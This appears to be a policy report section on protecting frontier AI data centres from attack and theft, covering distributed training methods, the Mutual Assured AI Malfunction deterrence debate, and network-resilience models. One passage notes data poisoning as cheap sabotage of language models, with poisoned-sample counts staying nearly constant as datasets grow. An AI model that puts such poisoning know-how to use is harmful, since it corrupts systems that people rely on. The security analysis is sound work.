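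According to UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground*, an underground data centre costs 30–40% more to build than an ordinary one, because of waterproofing, ventilation, fire suppression and evacuation systems. That may be affordable for AI, since the chips cost more than the building. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that the buildings for a 10-gigawatt cluster would cost about $90 billion and the chips about $150 billion. An extra 30–40% on the buildings would add only 11–15% to their combined cost.

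Scale is a bigger obstacle. Experts expect Russia to build five to ten underground data centres by 2031, each with 5–10 megawatts. Together they would have at most 100 megawatts, about a tenth of the power of Amazon's New Carlisle site. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a gigawatt site inside a mountain would still need large cooling equipment outside, as well as power lines. An attacker could hit those instead. The chips would probably survive, and the operator could restart them after repairing the power and cooling.

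### Why training is hard to spread

Training is much harder to spread across sites than websites and databases are. In each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of data, calculate adjustments to the weights, and combine those adjustments before starting the next step. They may do this several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. *Agora* (2026), a proposal for training over the internet, says that conventional training assumes fast links in a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator.

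Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows how slow training over ordinary connections would be. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), took about 235,000 updates to train. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, exchanging each update would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

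A rich developer can lay its own fibre. In Epoch AI's calculation for the 10-gigawatt cluster, 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of cable, train a model of 72 trillion parameters together. They take about five seconds to process each batch, and Epoch AI wanted communication to add no more than 250 milliseconds. Light covers the distance in 24 milliseconds, which leaves most of the 250 for sending data. Sending the data in that time would take links of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings.

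Nobody has built a network like this for training, but companies have split training between locations on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Fast links between sites make it easier to find enough power, which was Epoch AI's purpose, but they do little to protect against an attack. All 23 sites have to complete each step together, so losing one could halt the whole run until engineers reorganised it. Epoch AI lists extra points of failure and the difficulty of getting permits in many places among the disadvantages of spreading sites. It expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get enough power.

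### Synchronising less often

To keep training after losing a site, the sites have to depend on one another less. Most recent methods build on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It works like this:

1. Every site starts with a complete copy of the weights, θ, and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for *H* steps.
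3. Each site *m* subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get its overall change, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average their changes. With *M* sites, the average is Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M)/*M*.
5. They use this average to update the old weights, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds, and start again from the result.

The sites communicate once every *H* steps instead of at every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. The original DiLoCo experiments raised *H* to as much as 500 with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them one at a time while the chips keep computing, which avoids a burst of traffic at the end of each round.

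Developers can also round the numbers they send. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) cut them from 16 bits to 4, which reduces that traffic to a quarter, and the model's error rose by only 0.09%. At 2 bits, the error rose by 32%.

The earlier versions still make every site wait for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this requirement. A central synchroniser collects fragments from whichever sites respond, waits briefly for slower sites and sends back a merged version. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. After a long time offline, a site copies the current state from a working site and rejoins.

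Douillard and colleagues used a method called Decoupled DiLoCo to train models of up to 9 billion parameters in eight separate groups of chips, and the models scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. In their simulation of a run on 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, conventional training did useful work for 58% of the available time, even when it could continue with fewer chips. Decoupled DiLoCo raised that to 88% with eight groups and 93% with sixteen.

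The team then trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. Training ran at about the same speed as it would have in one data centre. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation, but calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a developer planning a large conventional run would reserve much more bandwidth.

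These results are encouraging for defence, but the simulated failures were random. A deliberate attacker would look for the synchroniser, which the design puts on especially reliable machines. The synchroniser needs only ordinary processors, so a developer could probably afford a spare in another city.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) comes closer to testing the loss of a site. It describes a small model trained across three supercomputers. Sites dropped out four times during one run without any loss of training data. But the model ended up worse at predicting text than one trained in a single place, with a perplexity of 34.7 against 28.2 (lower is better).

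Estimates differ on how much distributed training reduces model quality. Epoch AI calculates from earlier results that going from one group of chips to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that the methods work better as models grow, and Google's results also suggest this. The loss in quality may therefore be small for a developer with a handful of large sites.

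The published tests are still far below the scale of the strongest models. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a method for models above 100 billion parameters. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest completed runs over the public internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional runs. Compute for the internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for conventional ones. But Epoch AI doubted that the small companies doing internet runs could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Leading developers already have the chips, so for them the main uncertainty is whether the methods work at full scale.

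### Serving a model from many sites

Inference is much easier to spread across sites. A model's answer to one customer doesn't depend on its answers to others, so each site can work alone with its own copy of the weights. If a site goes down, software can send its customers' requests to another. Using a server 2,000 kilometres away adds 20 milliseconds, which hardly matters when an answer takes several seconds. Without spare capacity at the other sites, though, customers will have to wait longer or accept a smaller model.

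Part of training now resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score best. Writing the attempts takes much of the computing time, and the model that writes them can be a few updates out of date, so distant sites don't have to wait for each new version. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way using more than 800 machines or clusters. Writing the attempts used four times as much compute as updating the weights. As developers do more of this kind of training, they can spread more of their work across sites.

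### Fixed costs, perimeters and extra copies

Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, points out that every site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. Each site also needs its own guards and vetted staff. At the illustrative $500 million per site used earlier for fixed security costs, securing ten sites would cost $5 billion, about 3% of Epoch AI's figure of $150 billion for the chips in a 10-gigawatt cluster. Securing 200 sites of 50 megawatts each would cost $100 billion. Fixed costs are therefore a good argument against hundreds of small sites but a fairly weak one against ten big ones.

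Air defence may be harder to provide at many sites. Interceptors protect a limited area and are scarce in wartime, so a country with ten distant sites may have to leave some of them poorly defended. An attacker can target those, though it gains less from hitting each one.

The most serious objection to spreading training across sites is that it could make the weights easier to steal. In Decoupled DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model, and a site that rejoins receives another copy over the network. In the main experiments, the fragments sent over 24 steps add up to the whole model, so at five seconds a step, a full set of weights would cross the link every two minutes. Encryption can protect the data in transit, but a thief inside one of the sites could use a link this fast to get the weights out quickly. Training this way is also incompatible with a tight cap on outgoing data,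 and the draft SL5 standard's one-facility rule excludes it.

Inference has the same weakness, but a developer could reduce the risk by running its strongest model at only a few well-guarded sites and spreading older or weaker models more widely.

A developer could also split the weights among sites. Pluralis Research, a start-up, trained an 8-billion-parameter model whose layers were divided among many machines, so that no machine needed to hold all of it. If a developer cut a model into four parts and kept each part at two of eight sites, a thief would have to breach at least four sites to get the whole model, whereas one would be enough if each site held a complete copy. But an attacker could stop the model by destroying the two sites that held the same part. The sites would also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and although Pluralis compressed this traffic by up to 100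 times, its model was tiny by the standards of the leading laboratories.

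## The case for leaving data centres open to attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers might each be safer if their largest AI projects stayed exposed to attack by the others, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hardening and dispersal, by contrast, assume that a country is safer when attacks on its data centres fail. Hendrycks directs the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

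### Why exposure might keep the peace

The argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Either way, rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival.
2. Rivals can spy on a large AI project and sabotage it fairly easily.
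3. They would therefore sabotage a bid for dominance before it succeeded.
4. A state that expects this has little to gain from making the bid.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the first premise could hold even if the leading countries are only months apart. A short lead could grow very quickly, they say, once AI systems do all the research that improves AI. They call this an intelligence recursion, and it is their main example of a bid for dominance.

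To support the second premise, they point out that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* warned that relatively cheap attacks could disable top AI data centres for months.

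The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power holds back because the victim of an attack would retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state holds back because its rivals would sabotage its AI project before it was finished. The rivals need to be confident that the sabotage will work, but they don't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the sabotage can work even if nobody finds out who did it.

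### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder. It starts with spying, then moves to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and then to open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres are a last resort, though states could also go further and threaten assets that have nothing to do with AI. A state that climbs the ladder slowly gives its rival several chances to back down, and may find that a mild attack is enough.

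States have been willing to sabotage each other's strategic projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and more recent cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. But Germany and Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building large data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. Nuclear powers kept missile silos away from big cities during the Cold War for the same reason. Fewer deaths at a data centre would make it easier for both governments to avoid escalating further. Stargate UAE is near an air base, so it is poorly located by this standard.

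States would also have to make clear which projects they would attack, so that none of them bombs a data centre that only runs consumer chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to allow inspections, which would make states less dependent on spies.

### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM is partly a prediction that states will sabotage bids for dominance, and partly a recommendation that they keep their AI projects open to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the original paper did not separate the two. A commenter on their essay, writing on behalf of the proposal, agrees that the paper could have been clearer. The commenter says that large AI projects are vulnerable now, and that states should try to keep them that way as the technology changes. States might agree to keep their chips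 in central sites, for example, or threaten to sabotage a rival's large underground data centre.

A government that accepts the prediction of sabotage might still reasonably reject the recommendation and harden its data centres as fast as it can. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to be credible enough that nobody has to carry it out, and they say they are not calling for attacks.

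### Which defences MAIM would discourage

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is the precedent for deliberately staying vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a country that could shoot down incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. If a state buries its data centres or surrounds them with air defences, its rivals may conclude that it is preparing a bid for dominance.

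Hendrycks and colleagues still want developers to keep model weights away from terrorists and watch for disloyal insiders, since stolen weights could help small groups cause mass harm. But they warn that "superpower-proof" security would raise the risk of escalation. The security they favour is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, well short of SL5.

Strong protection against theft can be destabilising because it also keeps out spies, and a rival that can't see what a project is doing may fear the worst. Theft is also arguably a form of sabotage, according to a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, because a rival can use stolen weights to catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". An air-gapped SL5 site could create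 that situation, even though it is meant to prevent theft.

Leaving data centres physically exposed to rival states also exposes them to everyone else. A company can set its computer security at a level that stops criminals but not intelligence agencies, because agencies have more skill. But if power lines are left exposed so that China could cut them, a terrorist group with a few drones could cut them too. MAIM also offers little protection against threats such as the one Iran made to Stargate UAE, which was not about AI dominance.

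### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. A developer can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere, and a determined state could spread the work over many sites or put it underground. An attacker also risks retaliation. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

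They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger, clear attribution and near-certain retaliation, and find most of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these matter only for retaliation, whereas MAIM is about prevention. This answers the objection about attribution well, but it makes the doubts about effectiveness more serious, because a preventive attack that fails leaves the rival's project running and may start a war.

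David Abecassis, writing for himself in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, also expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Developers who discover tampering in a training run can go back to an earlier checkpoint. In the war games he has seen, which he acknowledges are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept progressing, but more slowly.

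RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a related problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state may as well ignore the threat and continue its project, because the worst that can happen is that it loses the project, which it would have to give up anyway if it obeyed.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop the race. Threats against the riskiest methods, above all fully automated research, give a state a reason to choose safer ones, and it can continue the rest of its AI work. A state that insists on racing must divert money from research to protection. If it hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn that it is hostile and can consider stronger measures. The point about safer methods is persuasive, because a state that complies gives up only its riskiest work rather than losing everything. In the last part of their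 reply, though, they seem to concede that sabotage alone may not be enough and must be backed by the threat of a wider conflict.

### Where to draw the line

Deterrence also requires the other side to know what it must not do. Abecassis thinks fully automated AI research is a poor red line because it comes so late. If the remaining steps to superintelligence took only days or weeks, rivals might have no time to notice and respond. A developer could also approach the line gradually, handing over a little more of its research to AI each month, without giving rivals a clear reason to strike.

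An earlier line, based on what models can do, is hard to apply. Developers can't reliably predict the abilities of their next model, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government has to judge all this from outside. MAIM is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but Abecassis points out that this is circular, because they need inspections to know when to make the threat.

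Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks might lead it to use nuclear weapons, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. If verbal warnings fail, a state can use mild sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

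The comparison with the power grid is weaker evidence than suggested, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it. A vague red line is also riskier when the response is preventive. A state can see whether an attack has caused a blackout, but a state considering sabotaging an AI project has to guess what the project will become.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or at the concentration of compute in data centres. Both are easier to see from outside and to stop in time. But states would then be deterring all advanced AI development and would have to give up some of its benefits.

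### Seeing what a rival is doing

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, focuses on what happens when intelligence agencies make mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new training method and do nothing while China takes the lead.

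Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, although it needed much less infrastructure than leading American models.
- Progress may come in bursts that are too fast for agencies to follow.
- At least a dozen American laboratories are working on frontier models, some of them at several sites.
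- Spying to check on a rival looks much like spying to steal from it, so monitoring could itself cause a crisis.

A government that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough can wait for better information or attack at once. Arnold fears that each side will feel pressure to attack first because it knows the other faces this choice.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM would at least add inspections and regular talks. They are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway. However, MAIM would make mistakes more dangerous, because sabotage would be the expected response to an alarming report. The inspections would reduce that danger, though Arnold points out that some of the verification technology doesn't exist yet and might arrive too late.

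### Stability in a crisis

RAND's objections go furthest, because they suggest MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. MAIM, by contrast, would keep each side permanently ready to strike first. He and his colleagues foresaw a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because neither side would have a clear signal of when its rival's AI had become dangerous.

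Mazarr also doubts the threat, saying that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He is probably right about an attack on a whole national industry, but an attacker who wanted to stop only one developer, such as SpaceXAI with its two main sites, could choose far fewer targets.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotaging its project would be self-defence. They also argue that without MAIM, frightened states would still attack, but with fewer rules. The first point is about who would be to blame for a war, which would do little to reduce the harm if one broke out. The second depends on how likely states are to attack in the first place, and experts disagree widely about that.

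Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could seize control. Under his alternative, which is close to the reverse of MAIM, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would also hide, disperse and harden their facilities so that a surprise attack could not succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's case would be much weaker if AI progress were sudden, because the state that fell behind might have no time to catch up.

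### After the strikes of 2026

Wildeford and Delaney objected that governments regarded missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. The strikes of 2026 weaken that objection. In October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by the Russian internet company Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. Each country attacked even though its own data centres were exposed. But the two were already at war, and neither was trying to prevent a bid for AI dominance, so the strikes do not directly test MAIM.

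Since the strikes, some analysts have treated rival states' AI industries as military targets. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory in which each of two countries builds up its own chips, power, water, data and skilled workforce while trying to degrade the other's. It also points to sabotage by data poisoning, which takes few resources and isn't yet in the model. Experiments suggest that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows.

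In August, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former US official Jacob Stokes for the Washington think tank CNAS, considered what a country might do if its rival reached human-level AI first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes suggested sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and treated missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. The MAIM ladder has much the same order. This suggests that policy analysts now take such attacks seriously, but not that the attacks would work.

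### When a rival would strike, wait or bargain

A small model can show how these arguments fit together. Suppose one state leads in AI and a rival has to decide whether to attack the leader's project, wait, or make a deal in which both slow down and accept inspections. The rival values the present balance of power at 100 and being dominated at 0. Its choice depends on three probabilities:

- *p* is the chance, as the rival sees it, that the project will bring dominance if nobody interferes.
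- *s* is the chance that a strike would stop the project.
- *h* is the chance that the leader would continue in secret after a deal.

A strike also costs the rival 20 points in expected retaliation, and a deal costs it 10 because it has to slow down too. The three choices are then worth:

- Wait: 100 × (1 − *p*)
- Strike: 100 × (1 − *p* × (1 − *s*)) − 20
- Deal: 100 × (1 − *p* × *h*) − 10

The probabilities and costs are invented, so only the pattern matters.

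| Situation | *p* | *s* | *h* | Wait | Strike | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few visible sites, serious threat | 50% | 80% | 10% | 50 | 70 | 85 |
| Few visible sites, remote threat | 10% | 80% | 10% | 90 | 78 | 89 |
| Many visible sites, serious threat | 50% | 30% | 10% | 50 | 45 | 85 |
| Hidden sites | 80% | 30% | 60% | 20 | 24 | 42 |

MAIM works as intended when there are a few visible sites and a serious threat. The rival would rather strike than wait, so the leader has to take the threat seriously. Both then have a reason to make a deal, which the rival prefers to a strike. But this depends on how much harm the rival expects from retaliation. If it feared nuclear war and rated that harm at 50 instead of 20, a strike would be worth only 40, and the rival would wait.

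When the threat is remote, a rival does best to wait. The danger is a false alarm of the kind Arnold describes. At these values, a rival that can't get a deal switches from waiting to striking when its estimate of *p* reaches 25%, so wrongly raising that estimate from 10% to 50% would lead it to strike.

The leader can try to keep the rival's estimate below that point. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, for example by writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. Such promises are hard to believe, because a state that gained overwhelming power might change its mind or its government. But the rival only has to trust them enough that war seems worse than waiting.

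Dispersal makes a strike less likely to succeed, so the rival now prefers striking to waiting only if it puts *p* above 67%. This supports Mazarr's view that resilience can prevent attacks. But dispersal also takes away the rival's leverage, because the leader can ignore a threat that the rival would not carry out. The leader may then refuse a deal, and the race may continue, unless the leader has its own reasons to slow down, such as fear of losing control of its AI.

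Hidden sites are more dangerous than dispersed sites that everyone can see. Hiding sites makes a strike less likely to work, but the rival may assume the worst about them. In the table, the rival slightly prefers striking to waiting, even though the strike will probably fail. A deal is worth only about half as much as it is with visible sites, because inspectors can't check a site they don't know about.

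A very large site would be difficult to hide, though. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and estimates that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that ordinary industrial buildings would be the easiest places to hide one, since deliveries and staff would attract little attention.

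The riskiest time may be while the leader is still dispersing or burying its data centres. If the sites are still few and visible and the threat to a rival is serious, the rival can strike now for 70 points, or let the work finish and get 50 if it can't reach a deal. A leader that starts early, while dominance still seems remote, gives its rivals less reason to attack before the work is done.

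## Whether concentration raises the risk

Extra copies of a model make it harder to destroy but easier to steal, so whether concentration raises the risk depends on the attacker's aim. Two formulas show how large each effect is.

### One theft, or the loss of every copy

Suppose a developer keeps the weights at *n* sites. Over a year, each site has a probability *p* of leaking its copy and a probability *q* of losing it to an attack. If the sites are independent, meaning that what happens at one makes no difference to the others, the developer's overall risks are:

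- At least one theft: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ
- Loss of every copy: *q*ⁿ

The table uses invented values of 5% for *p* and 20% for *q*. The last column gives the theft risk per site that would keep the total at 5%.

| Sites | At least one theft | Loss of every copy | Theft risk allowed per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.03% | 1.0% |
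| 10 | 40.1% | 0.00001% | 0.5% |

With ten sites, the developer has to cut the theft risk at each one to about a tenth of its original level to be as safe from theft as it was with one site. The chance of losing every copy falls to about one in ten million, but most of that benefit comes from the second copy, which lowers the risk of total loss by 16 percentage points. The third lowers it by only about 3, and each of these two copies adds between 4 and 5 points to the risk of theft.

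The best number of copies depends on how the owner weighs theft against total loss. At these values, an owner who considers them equally bad should keep two copies. The best number is one if theft is ten times as bad, and four if total loss is ten times as bad. Fear of destruction is therefore a good reason to keep a few copies, but not dozens. An owner can also guard a backup more tightly than a working copy, because nobody has to run it. An encrypted drive in a vault, with no network connection, should add much less than 5 points to the risk of theft.

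### A flaw that all the sites share

Real sites often share software, suppliers or power lines, so they are seldom independent. Suppose 2 percentage points of each site's risk of theft, and 2 points of its risk of destruction, come from a shared cause that affects every site at once. If *c* is the probability of the shared cause, and *p*′ and *q*′ are the remaining risks at each site, the formulas become:

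- At least one theft: 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*′)ⁿ
- Loss of every copy: *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*′ⁿ

For a single site to face the same 5% and 20% as before, *p*′ has to be about 3.1% and *q*′ about 18.4%.

| Sites | Theft, independent sites | Theft, shared flaw | Total loss, independent sites | Total loss, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 10.7% | 0.8% | 2.6% |
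| 10 | 40.1% | 28.2% | 0.00001% | 2.0% |

The shared flaw makes extra copies somewhat less dangerous, because a thief who can already enter one site gains nothing by entering nine more. But it also removes much of the protection that extra copies give against loss, because the risk of losing every copy never falls below 2%, the probability of the shared cause, however many sites the developer adds.

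Buying from different suppliers would prevent a single flaw from affecting every site, but it would also give a thief ten different systems to try, raising the risk of theft back up to 40%. It would also stretch the developer's security staff. A reasonable compromise is to use one well-tested design at all the working sites and store the backup on a quite different system.

### How much capacity one strike removes

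Chips differ from weights because losing even some of the chips is harmful. Suppose one developer has 50% of its chips at its largest site, 20% at the next and 10% at each of three others, while a rival spreads its chips equally over five sites. If an accident destroys one of a developer's sites at random, that developer loses 20% of its capacity on average, whichever of the two it is. An attacker who chooses the site can destroy 50% of the first developer's capacity but only 20% of the rival's. With two strikes, the attacker can destroy 70% of the first developer's capacity and 40% of the rival's.

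The average loss from an accident is 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of sites, whatever their sizes, because the sites' shares add up to 100%. A company's record of fires and pump failures is therefore a poor guide to its exposure to attack, which depends on its largest site. By this measure, Anthropic and SpaceXAI were both badly exposed in late 2025.

Making the sites more equal in size reduces the damage from a strike without making theft more likely, because it adds no copies of the weights. Adding sites makes theft more likely unless the new ones run only weaker models. But a developer may want one very large site for training.

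### Stages in series and in parallel

Data centres that can each do the same work are in parallel, so their capacities add up. Stages are in series if the work has to pass through all of them, and the stage with the least capacity then limits the output. AI compute production is mostly in series, because companies have to design chips, manufacture them, combine them with memory and install them in buildings with power and cooling.

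Suppose chip factories can supply 100 new data halls a year, memory makers can supply 80, and there are grid connections for 120. The industry can then open 80 halls. An attacker who destroyed a fifth of chip production would not change that number, but one who destroyed a fifth of memory production would cut it to 64. The best target is therefore the stage with the least spare capacity, which may not be the largest or the most expensive.

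If a supply chain depends on five stages, each with an independent 95% chance of working, the whole chain works only 77% of the time. With two suppliers at every stage, each able to meet full demand alone, this rises to almost 99%. If one stage still has a single supplier, the figure is 94%, and that stage accounts for most of the remaining risk. Spreading computing across ten distant data centres therefore does little to protect a developer's future growth if they all need chips from the same factory.

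How quickly the damage appears depends on the stage attacked. Installed chips can keep working for years after an attack on the factory that made them, but a data centre that loses its grid connection stops when its backup power runs out.

### Random failures and attacks on hubs

Electricity and data can usually take more than one route, so power grids and communication networks are more complicated than a chain of stages. Network models represent them as nodes, such as substations or routers, joined by links. A hub is a node with many links.

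*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) is the best-known study of how networks respond to accidents and attacks. The researchers compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so nodes had four links on average. In the random network, most nodes had close to four. The other network was scale-free. It grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few large hubs and many nodes with few links. The researchers then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected.

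The scale-free network coped very well with accidents. When 5% of its nodes failed at random, the average distance between the others, counted in links, did not change. When the researchers removed the best-connected 5% instead, the distance doubled, and the network fell apart once they had removed about 18%. This is because random failures mostly hit the many minor nodes, whereas an attacker can target the hubs. In the random network, the choice of nodes made little difference to distances.

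Albert and colleagues found the same pattern in a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each a network run by one organisation. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the distances between the rest, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled them. Removing about 3% in this targeted way broke the map into disconnected pieces.

Percolation theory, which studies when scattered pieces join into one large cluster, explains these thresholds. A random network holds together as long as the average node has more than one surviving neighbour. If nodes have *k* links on average and a share *f* of them fails at random, the average node keeps *k*(1 − *f*) neighbours, so the network breaks up when *f* reaches 1 − 1/*k*, a formula given in Albert and Barabási's 2002 review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*. With four links per node, the threshold is 75%. The original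 paper gave a threshold of 28% for both accidents and attacks, but the review shows that attacks break up a random network well before accidents do, so the 28% probably applies only to attacks.

Barabási's textbook *Network Science* estimates the thresholds for several real networks:

| Network | Random loss that breaks it up | Targeted loss that breaks it up |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 92% | 16% |
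| Email contacts | 92% | 4% |
| Power grid | 61% | 20% |

The power grid is the most relevant of these to data centres. It has no very large hubs, yet it breaks up after a third as many losses when an attacker chooses the nodes as when they fail at random. A network can therefore be vulnerable to targeted attack without being scale-free.

### Cascades of overload

These models count connections but ignore how much each node has to carry. When a node fails, its work moves to others, which may then fail too. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, simulated this in four steps:

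1. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route. A node's load is the number of these routes that pass through it.
2. Each node can handle (1 + α) times its starting load, where α is its spare capacity.
3. The researchers remove one node, and the traffic finds new routes.
4. Any overloaded node fails, and the traffic moves again. This continues until no node is overloaded.

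In scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes with 20% spare capacity, removing a single high-load node disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, removing one high-load node shrank the largest connected part of the network by more than 20%. Removing one node at random usually did little. In networks where every node had three links, neither random nor targeted removal caused a cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity.

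Motter and Lai also tested a map of the power grid in the western United States. Removing one node with a very high load cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even when every node had 100% spare capacity. Removing one of the nodes with the most links did not cause a large cascade, so an attacker or defender who looked only at the number of links would have picked the wrong node.

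Data centres that share customers can also overload one another. If one of five equal sites fails, each of the other four has to take on 25% more work. If they have only 10% spare capacity, all four are overloaded, and if one of them crashes, the remaining three face 67% more work than normal. Operators can stop this by refusing some requests or making customers wait. Similarly, *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (Motter, 2004) found that, in networks generally, shutting down selected nodes and links straight after an attack made the cascade of failures much smaller.

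### Networks that depend on each other

A power grid needs communications to control it, and communications need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which every node relies on exactly one partner in the other network. A node stops working if its partner does, or if it loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network. When some power stations fail, their partners in the communication network fail as well. This cuts off other communication nodes, so the power stations that rely on them also fail, and the cascade continues between the networks until no more nodes fail.

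A single random network with an average of *k* links per node survives as long as more than 1/*k* of its nodes do. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that two interdependent random networks need more than 2.4554/*k*. With four links per node, the pair collapses when 39% of the nodes fail at random, instead of 75% for a single network. The pair also collapses abruptly, whereas a single network shrinks gradually, as *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains. Just before the threshold, about 31% of the pair's nodes still work, and just after it almost none do.

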